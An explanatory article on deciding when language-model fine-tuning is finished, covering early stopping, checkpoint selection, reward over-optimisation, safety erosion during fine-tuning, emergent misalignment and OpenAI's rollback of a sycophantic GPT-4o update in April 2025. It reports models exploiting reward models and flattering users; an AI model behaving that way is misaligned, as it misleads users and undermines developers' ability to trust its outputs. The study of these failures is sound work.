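# When Is Fine-Tuning Finished? Stopping Criteria and the Unmeasured Side Effects of Repeated Training

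## What is fine-tuning, and what could "finished" mean?

Fine-tuning is the training a developer gives a language model after it has learned to predict text. It turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. All of this work is also called post-training. A company that sells access to a model repeats it for each new version, and each time someone has to decide that the model is good enough to stop training.

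Developers decide when to stop fine-tuning based on partial evidence, such as a rising score, a set of tests, and some conversations that staff have read, because no measurement shows that the model's behaviour is now right. The same training can also change behaviour that none of this evidence covers.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining commonly uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026).

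The result is a base model, which completes text. Lambert's RLHF Book gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and some stray text from web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning produces much of that difference. The developer collects prompts with good responses written by people or other models, and trains the model to make those responses more likely. The objective is still to predict the next token, but on different data. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million two years later.

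In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to a prompt and a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward. The update then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, without needing an example response. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons in which people, or now often another AI model, picked the better of two responses. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, it estimates the chance that a judge prefers the first as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the first response scores one point higher, the estimate is 73%. For mathematics and code, the developer can do without a reward model, because a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Lambert calls these verifiable rewards.

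Large developers combine several signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines and whether users like the response. How these signals are weighted shapes the model's behaviour at the end of training, and OpenAI says choosing the right set is difficult.

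### A model is a distribution over responses

A model may give different answers to the same question because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Training changes those probabilities. A model's output distribution is the probability it assigns to each possible response to each prompt it may receive.

The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that each prompt has only three possible responses. One training step on the first prompt rewarded the cautious answer. The training did not use the second prompt.

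| Prompt | Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| My code passes its tests. Can I ship it? | Yes, ship it. | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| | Probably, but have someone review it first. | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| | What does the code do? | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| | Probably Canberra, but check an atlas first. | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| | Sydney. | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probabilities for each prompt must sum to one, so the cautious answer can gain 0.30 only if the other two lose a total of 0.30. The response that asks a question about the code lost half its probability, even though nobody decided that the model should ask fewer of these questions.

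KL divergence puts a number on the size of the change. For each response, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results:

KL(new‖old) = 0.35 ln(0.35/0.60) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10)
= −0.1886 + 0.4159 − 0.0347 ≈ 0.193

Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping old and new in the formula changes the result to 0.185, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that practitioners often call it one. For the Australian prompt, the divergence is about 0.027.

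Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token responses. Developers instead estimate it by sampling responses from the new model, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the difference. The estimate covers only the prompts they sampled, and it gives little weight to rare responses. If the probability of a dangerous answer rose from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, its own term in the sum would be 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the figure for the harmless change above.

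The Australian rows stand for something that happens in real training. A model has one set of weights for all prompts, so an adjustment that changes the answer to one prompt can move the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how. For one small training step on prompt u, the change in the log-probabilities of responses to another prompt o is approximately

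Δ log π(y | o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

Here η is the step size, and G(u) is the gap between the model's current prediction for the training prompt u and the training target. K(o, u) measures how much the model's predictions for prompts o and u depend on the same weights in the same way, and A(o) keeps the probabilities for o summing to one. Training on u has almost no effect on the predictions for o when K is close to zero, but it changes them when K is large, even if no one intended that.

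They tested this on small models (Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion), which they fine-tuned on 5,000 examples while checking the probabilities of many kinds of response every 25 updates. The probability of the example responses rose throughout. The probability of paraphrases of them, which the model never saw, rose at first and then fell as the example responses took up more of the total. The probability of scrambled word sequences only fell. Good answers to other training questions also kept gaining probability as answers to the question at hand, even though they made no sense there. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from another. They measured only the probabilities of prepared responses in small models, so their results don't show how often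 such mixed-up answers appear in ordinary use or in a model a hundred times larger.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. When the worse response was already improbable, lowering its probability further mostly raised the probability of whatever response was already most likely, and even the better response in the pair could become less probable. In one experiment, the average log-probability of the model's most likely continuation rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while nearly every other response tracked became less probable.

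### How a new version is made

A run is one continuous stretch of training with fixed data and reward signals. During a run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A round is one pass of post-training that ends in a candidate for release, and a version is a model that users have received.

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates ChatGPT. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after GPT-4o's launch. Each update involved new post-training, in which OpenAI took a pretrained base model, fine-tuned it on a broad set of ideal responses, and then applied reinforcement learning with a mix of reward signals. A new version may therefore be trained from a base model rather than from the previous version. Staff often test many small adjustments to the process separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model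 and evaluate it for launch.

Testing each adjustment separately shows what each one does, but not what they do together, because the combined model has a new output distribution that the separate tests did not cover. Two changes that each shift some probability in an acceptable direction may shift it too far when they act on the same weights, or one may weaken a signal that was limiting the other.

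A round can also contain many runs. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open account of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team post-trained its largest model. The team started from the last mid-training checkpoint (mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on more selective data) and used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts from it. They specialised in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes. Tests of the merged model revealed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs AI agents, so the team added a last stage of supervised fine-tuning to address them. The training took 13.3 days. The team published 380 checkpoints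 across all six models and all stages, including pretraining.

### Three decisions

Someone who calls a model finished may mean that training has stopped, that the team has picked the copy it will keep, or that the model is ready for users. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Stopping a run means ending the updates. Lambert describes a reinforcement learning run that lasted about 28 days on 224 GPUs. The run trained Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and performance was still improving when the team had to stop.

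Choosing a checkpoint means deciding which saved copy of the model to use, and the last one is not necessarily the best. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports scores for four checkpoints from one run on 67 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The checkpoint from step 75 solved 46 tasks and the one from step 100 solved 52.5 on average, but those from steps 125 and 158 had begun to lose performance. Scores alone do not always decide the choice. The team behind *Paritok-4B* (2026), a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read, trained for 2,538 steps but released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because only that one passed all four trials on real workloads. The team says a reader who repeated the published comparison would pick step 2,200.

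Releasing a version means making a candidate available to users. OpenAI first runs more tests and safety checks, has staff use the candidate, and tries it with a small share of users. The best checkpoint of a run can still be worse than the version people already have, in which case the right decision is to release nothing.

The mathematics defines an end point in a narrow sense. Many developers train the model to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is a number they choose. For a fixed reward and a fixed β, there is exactly one best distribution. Lambert's formula for it multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the cautious answer about shipping code earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. With β = 1, the cautious answer's probability at the optimum is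 0.54. With β = 0.1, it is above 0.999. Whoever sets β therefore decides where the training would end up, and the formula doesn't determine what β should be. Some recent recipes for AI agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the KL penalty. The optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses.

The training score is not the same as what the developer wants. The RLHF Book calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the score can keep rising after the quality of the responses has started to fall. Lambert, the book's author, exempts verifiable rewards because a checked answer is simply right or wrong. That is true of the answer, but a program that checks only the last line of a calculation gives a courteous solution and an insulting one the same reward if both reach the right answer, so it leaves most of the model's behaviour unscored.

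The alternative is to write down the desired behaviour and test for it. OpenAI has partly done this with its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour, and an accompanying test suite. On that suite, OpenAI found 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores depend on which situations the suite includes and how OpenAI turned general principles into marks, and GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* still lists how to evaluate adherence as an open question. Even a score of 100% would not settle for long whether a model was finished. OpenAI calls the Spec "an evolving document" and revises it as it learns from models already in use, so some of what the company wants from a model becomes clear only after release.

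## How do developers decide when to stop a run and which checkpoint to keep?

Under most stopping rules for a single run, the developer watches a score, ends the run when the score stops improving or the budget runs out, and keeps the checkpoint that scored best. The hard part is choosing the score. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on held-out examples can rise while the model's answers are still getting better, so a developer who relies on it stops too early. Relying on the reward in reinforcement learning can make a run too long, because the reward can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

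### Early stopping with patience

Before supervised fine-tuning starts, the developer sets aside some of the examples as a validation set, and measures the model's loss on it after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the held-out responses, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. It falls as long as the model learns patterns that carry over to new examples. Once the model starts to memorise its training examples, the validation loss usually rises, which is the standard sign of overfitting.

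Early stopping turns this into a rule. The developer picks a number T, called the patience. Whenever the validation loss reaches a new low, the training program saves a checkpoint and sets a counter to zero. After every epoch without a new low, it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches T, training ends and the developer keeps the last saved checkpoint.

Suppose the patience is 3 and the validation loss over six epochs is 1.20, 1.05, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. The loss is lowest at epoch 3 and doesn't improve in the next three epochs, so training stops after epoch 6 and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 3. Stopping there would miss any later improvement, such as a loss of 0.95 at epoch 7. A longer patience reduces that risk but uses more compute.

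Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, state the rule for any validation score v where higher is better. Training ends at the first epoch t for which

v(t − T) ≥ max[v(t − T + 1), …, v(t)]

or at a maximum number of epochs that the developer fixed in advance. A tie does not count as an improvement.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

The rule is only as good as v, and validation loss has been a poor guide for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes supervised fine-tuning for 16 epochs. The models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, yet further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Early stopping on the loss would have kept the checkpoint from epoch 1. OpenAI instead chose its final supervised model by the reward model's score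 on the validation set.

A year later, *LIMA* (2023) reported the same problem with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained for 15 epochs on only 1,000 examples. Perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, did not track the quality of the generated text, so the developers picked checkpoints by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, using 50 held-out examples. If half of the responses are good, the standard error on a set of 50 is 7 percentage points, so only a large difference between two checkpoints would stand out.

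Part of the explanation is that the loss measures the probability the model assigns to one particular response, when many others would be just as good. A model can move away from the labeller's wording and still write better answers. The average also gives great weight to a few very improbable tokens. Suppose training raises the probability of ten held-out tokens from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers that of an eleventh from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss on each of the ten falls by 0.34 and the loss on the eleventh rises by 4.6, so the average loss rises by 0.11 even though the model improved on ten of the eleven tokens. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in classifiers, with a small group of extreme losses pushing up the average while accuracy held steady or improved.

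Apicella and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, monitoring the quality the developer cares about, and found that its success depends on whether the score only picks the checkpoint or also ends the run. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets, recording every candidate score after each epoch. In one procedure, training always ran to the end and the score picked the checkpoint afterwards. In the other, the same score also ended the run after 20 epochs without improvement. For each choice, they calculated how far the selected checkpoint's test result fell short of the best checkpoint's in the complete run, as a share of the best result.

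The table gives the 95th percentile of that shortfall for the networks trained on tabular data with cross-entropy, the usual loss. The target was macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that gives every class equal weight.

| Use of the score | Validation loss (cross-entropy) | Macro-F1 on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a checkpoint after the full run | 31% | 17% |
| End the run and pick a checkpoint | 34% | 43% |

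No score was best in every case. The target measure was clearly better for picking a checkpoint but clearly worse for ending a run. A likely reason is that a measure based on counting right and wrong answers moves in jumps. It can stay flat for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, and the stopping rule then ends the run. On the image datasets, the target measure usually did well in both roles, but in one case the shortfall rose from 4% to 97% when the measure also controlled stopping.

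None of these networks was a language model, so the percentages don't transfer to fine-tuning a chatbot, but the distinction between the two roles does. Ending a run because of a noisy score leaves a team with no later checkpoints to choose from. If the team has the resources to train past the apparent optimum and saves checkpoints along the way, it can choose among them later by whatever measure it trusts most. OpenAI chose the supervised InstructGPT model this way.

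### When the reward rises and quality falls

In reinforcement learning, the score developers monitor is the reward that training is designed to raise. If the reward comes from a reward model, some of the increase comes from responses that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

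Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation develops. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called these the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the gold reward as optimisation progressed.

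They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone: the model generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. For both, they measured how far the output distribution had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R, which they set to zero at the start, followed two formulas:

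best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope of R is 1 − 0.2d, so R peaks at d = 5. The last column assumes that the proxy reward rises in proportion to d, as it roughly did at large distances.

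| d | KL divergence | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

True quality peaks at a KL divergence of 25. At 100 it is back where it started, while the proxy reward (last column) is twice what it was at 25. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would have no reason to stop.

These coefficients illustrate the shape of the curve but are not realistic for best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 25 would take about 200 billion responses to each prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 responses, a divergence of about 10. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of the larger experiment.

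For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and reaches zero at about 148. The decline after the peak is slower than in best-of-n, so a developer has more time to notice it, but it is also harder to see in noisy ratings.

A developer who knew α and β could calculate where to stop. But both depend on the reward model, and fitting them requires the expensive quality ratings the reward model was meant to replace. Using a larger proxy reward model or training it on more comparisons delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked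 at almost the same KL divergence.

They also tried the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without it. The penalty made the run level off earlier, so its effect was "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, recent recipes that drop the penalty also lose its early-stopping effect, so more depends on the number of steps and the choice of checkpoint.

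A limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out side effects, since a rare but dangerous response hardly affects the total. Gao and colleagues note that small, well-aimed changes can alter a model's behavior with little KL divergence, while other changes increase it without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

### What later work has changed

Direct preference optimisation and related methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a human-written one. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Correcting for length, a feature that models often exploit, did not stop over-optimisation and may have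 made it worse.

The 2022 formulas also left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(K, ln M). Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves an upper bound:

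gain ≤ σ √(2 min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here p is the share of all responses in the model that would be relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how far the model may move towards good responses. The second term limits how well anyone can know which responses are good, since M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest.

The KL budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, 10,000 comparisons support a budget of about 9.9, and 100,000 support about 12.2. Ten times as much data raises the upper bound on the gain by only 11%, so a team that spends more on labelling should let the model move only slightly further.

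To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised by best-of-n and by directly reweighting the probabilities of responses, so it is less certain how closely a full reinforcement learning run would follow the law. As in the 2022 work, "true quality" is another model's score, so a developer can't learn from either study when real users would start to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

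### Recent stopping rules

When a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics, there is no reward model to over-optimise, and the practical concern is wasted compute. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, tried to forecast when the reward will level off. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and the update favours those that beat the group's average. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, that prompt provides no signal, so learning slows as the model comes to solve most of the problems.

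They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one set of mathematics problems, adjusting only a small number of added weights. All four reward curves rose slowly for the first tenth of an epoch, quickly for the next tenth, and then flattened out. Their stopping rule compares the gain over the last k steps with the gain since the start:

(r_t − r_{t−k}) / (r_t − r_1) ≤ δ

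Suppose the average reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.60, and the last k steps contributed 0.004 of that 0.40 gain. The ratio of recent gain to total gain is 0.01, so a developer who set the threshold δ to 0.02 would stop.

The rule is sensible, but the evidence for a forecast is weak. Ghosh and colleagues place the start of the plateau at about 0.2 epochs but recommend stopping at 0.7 to 0.8, and they don't reconcile the two. They report that 20% to 30% of the improvement comes after the plateau begins, and many developers would want to keep that gain. The general formula they propose, R = R_steady(1 − exp(−t/M^0.3)), where M is model size, rises fastest at the first step, so it cannot reproduce the slow start they observed. They also tracked only the training reward. Longer runs on larger models can look quite different. Olmo 3.1, for example, was still improving when its run ended.

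*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and does not use the reward. It is designed for cloud platforms where many customers fine-tune models at once. The platform runs a separate evaluation at intervals. If the score drops twice in a row, the platform ends the job, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint. This differs slightly from patience. Scores of 70, 65, 66, 64 and 65 would end a run with a patience of 3, because nothing has beaten the 70, but they would not trigger EvalStop, because no two drops are consecutive.

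The test of the EvalStop rule simulated 200 jobs, 80% of them reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the simulated score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the declining jobs and wrongly ended 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the jobs it ended, 98.3% were declining. Ending every RLHF job at 65% of its planned length caught all the declining jobs but also cut off 64.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the declining jobs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

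These figures are so good partly because the simulated curves had little noise. When the evaluations became much noisier, the share of correct stops fell to 81% and the share of declining jobs caught fell to 70%. The savings also depend on evaluation frequency. With a check after every 15% of the run, a peak at 65% cannot produce two drops before the 90% mark, and EvalStop saved only 9.9% of the planned compute. Checking every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay real training records. The simulation also assumes that the evaluation score is the model's quality plus random noise. A real evaluation suite covers only part of a model's behaviour, and a decline in the rest would not trigger a stop.

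Evaluating every checkpoint takes compute, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, choose checkpoints using training records instead. For each checkpoint, they take the problems from the most recent training steps, rank them by the probability the model assigned to its own answers, and keep the few percent with the lowest probabilities. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those problems. The idea is that most checkpoints can solve the easy problems, so the hard ones separate good checkpoints from mediocre ones.

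They trained three models of at most 1 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, saved ten checkpoints per run, and compared their method with four others, including choosing by validation reward and taking the last checkpoint. Each training set gave 12 combinations of model and test. Their method came first or tied for first in 20 of the 36 combinations (6, 9 and 5 for the three training sets), more than any alternative they tried, but some other method did better in the remaining 16. The results also varied a lot between repeated runs. In one case, choosing by validation reward gave an average of 52.5% on a short competition test with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so a lead of a few points on that test is weak evidence that one method is better.

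The comparison also has a flaw. Nguyen and colleagues chose how many of the hardest problems the method should count based on accuracy on the MATH-500 test, which is also one of the four tests on which they report results. The reported figures for that test therefore partly reflect luck.

### Picking the best score also picks luck

The same thing happens whenever a developer scores several checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the test measures each with a standard error of one point. Some will score too high by chance, and the developer will pick one of those. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will be 1.54 points too high on average. With two checkpoints the bias is 0.56 points, and with a hundred it is 2.5.

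On real tests, the standard error is often larger than one point. A model that answers 75% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the highest scorer of ten equally good checkpoints would then score about 3 points above its true accuracy on average. This calculation assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent, but they are not fully independent because the checkpoints come from the same run and answer the same questions. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve the bias.

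Real checkpoints do differ, so picking the highest score is still worthwhile. How much of its lead is real depends on how the true differences compare with the noise. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the simplest form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true advantage is the measured advantage multiplied by

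Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of one point, half of the winner's measured lead is real on average. Under these assumptions, a higher measured score never implies a lower expected true score, so noise alone makes a developer overconfident but does not make choosing the highest score harmful. The fall in quality past the peak must have another cause, such as responses that exploit the reward model.

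Developers can correct for the inflated score by testing the chosen checkpoint on questions they didn't use to choose it. The Tülu 3 team did this for a whole recipe in 2024. They divided their evaluation suite into development tests, which they consulted while choosing data and settings, and unseen tests of similar skills, which they didn't use until the recipe was fixed. Both sets included a test of following instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The model did well on the development test but far worse on the unseen one, which had new kinds of instruction. An unseen test works only once, because it becomes a development test if the team goes back to improve a weak result on it.

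### What published recipes do

Published recipes differ more in their stopping criteria than in their training methods. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the team collected new comparisons and examples, partly with the help of the latest models, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. As the models improved, the team gave annotators harder prompts aimed at the remaining weaknesses. It also reduced its reliance on picking a single best checkpoint by averaging the weights of models trained with different data or settings. The averaged model is a new model, so it has to be tested again.

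The K2-Horizon and Paritok-4B teams put more weight on tests that resemble actual use. A reward curve would not have led the K2 team to add a stage of training or the Paritok team to choose the checkpoint it did.

In multi-stage training, the test used to choose a checkpoint may not cover what the model learned in earlier stages. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a model on several sources of preference data in turn. At each stage, the researchers choose the checkpoint using only held-out examples from the current source, so the one they keep could have unlearned an earlier source's preferences. Their main criterion is the share of held-out pairs in which training made the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. A checkpoint can score perfectly even if all the preferred responses have become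 less probable, as long as the rejected ones fell further.

### When task accuracy keeps rising and safety falls

Developers who use a score to decide when to stop a run will not catch damage to behaviour that the score does not measure. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show this within single runs in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned three chat models for up to 20 epochs on ordinary data, either school mathematics problems or questions paired with database queries. They then gave the models harmful requests from a standard test set and used a classifier to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests with which the model complied.

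| Model | Training data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| | Database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| | Database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| | Database queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

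The rate rose at every step in all six runs. Elsewhere, the paper gives the Qwen figure for five epochs on database queries as 21.8%, which doesn't change the pattern. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that performance on the trained task generally kept improving over the same period, so a developer with an early-stopping rule based on task accuracy would have seen no reason to stop.

In the Llama run on database queries, the task score rose from 26.4% to 98.3% in the first five epochs. The next fifteen epochs could add at most 1.7 points, but the attack success rate rose by another 16.5 points during them. Adding a general knowledge test to the stopping rule would not have helped, because the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was slightly higher after five epochs than before training, on both kinds of data.

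Stopping earlier limits the damage but does not avoid it, since more than half of the increase in that run had already happened by epoch 5. If the developer's limit were an attack success rate of 5%, no checkpoint in the table from either Llama run would be acceptable, and the developer would have to change the training itself. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose removing from each update the part that conflicts with refusing a sample harmful request. In their own tests, this reduced the Llama model's attack success rate after five epochs of training on database queries to zero and lowered its task score by 0.3 points. Four existing defences, which mix in safety examples or give them special weight, only slowed the rise.

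*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, typically developed late in a run in open models. The model had already completed 75% to 100% of its learning on the task by then, so keeping an earlier checkpoint could have avoided most of the misalignment with little loss of task performance. The researchers had no access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value instead. This avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They estimate, by extrapolating from the open models, that choosing among checkpoints would have avoided 95% to 100% of the misalignment.

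Refusals in the Llama model had weakened badly by the fifth epoch, while emergent misalignment mostly appeared near the end of learning, so a developer cannot protect against both with a fixed number of epochs. In both cases the researchers could tell when the change happened only because they already knew which behaviour to test and tested it on several checkpoints.

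## What is checked before release, and what do the checks leave out?

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. The checks at this stage cover far more behaviour than the score that guided training, but someone has to think of each one in advance. OpenAI described its checks in its May 2025 post on the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

| Check | What the developer does | Role at OpenAI in early 2025 |
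|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Runs the candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Estimate of how useful the model is |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Has experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use | Advice, with no fixed weight |
| Safety evaluations | Sends harmful requests, and questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Can block a release |
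| Tests for hallucination and deception | Measures how often the model invents facts or misleads | Mostly a record of progress |
| Frontier risk tests | Tests whether a very capable model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Part of the safety review |
| Red teaming | Has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave | Part of the safety review for frontier models and risky new products |
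| A/B test | Gives the candidate to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage | Estimate of whether users like it |

The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking help with something harmful. None checked whether the model agreed too much with ordinary users asking for advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

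One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

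Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can together favor flattery over honesty. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.66. Raising that share to 35% still leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.76 to 0.71. A second increase of the same size, to 50%, puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.65.

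The candidate GPT-4o update did well on the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its deployment tests measured it, and its research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because the A/B test users had responded well.

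By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

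The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or merely more agreeable. The test also measured what users liked at the time. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

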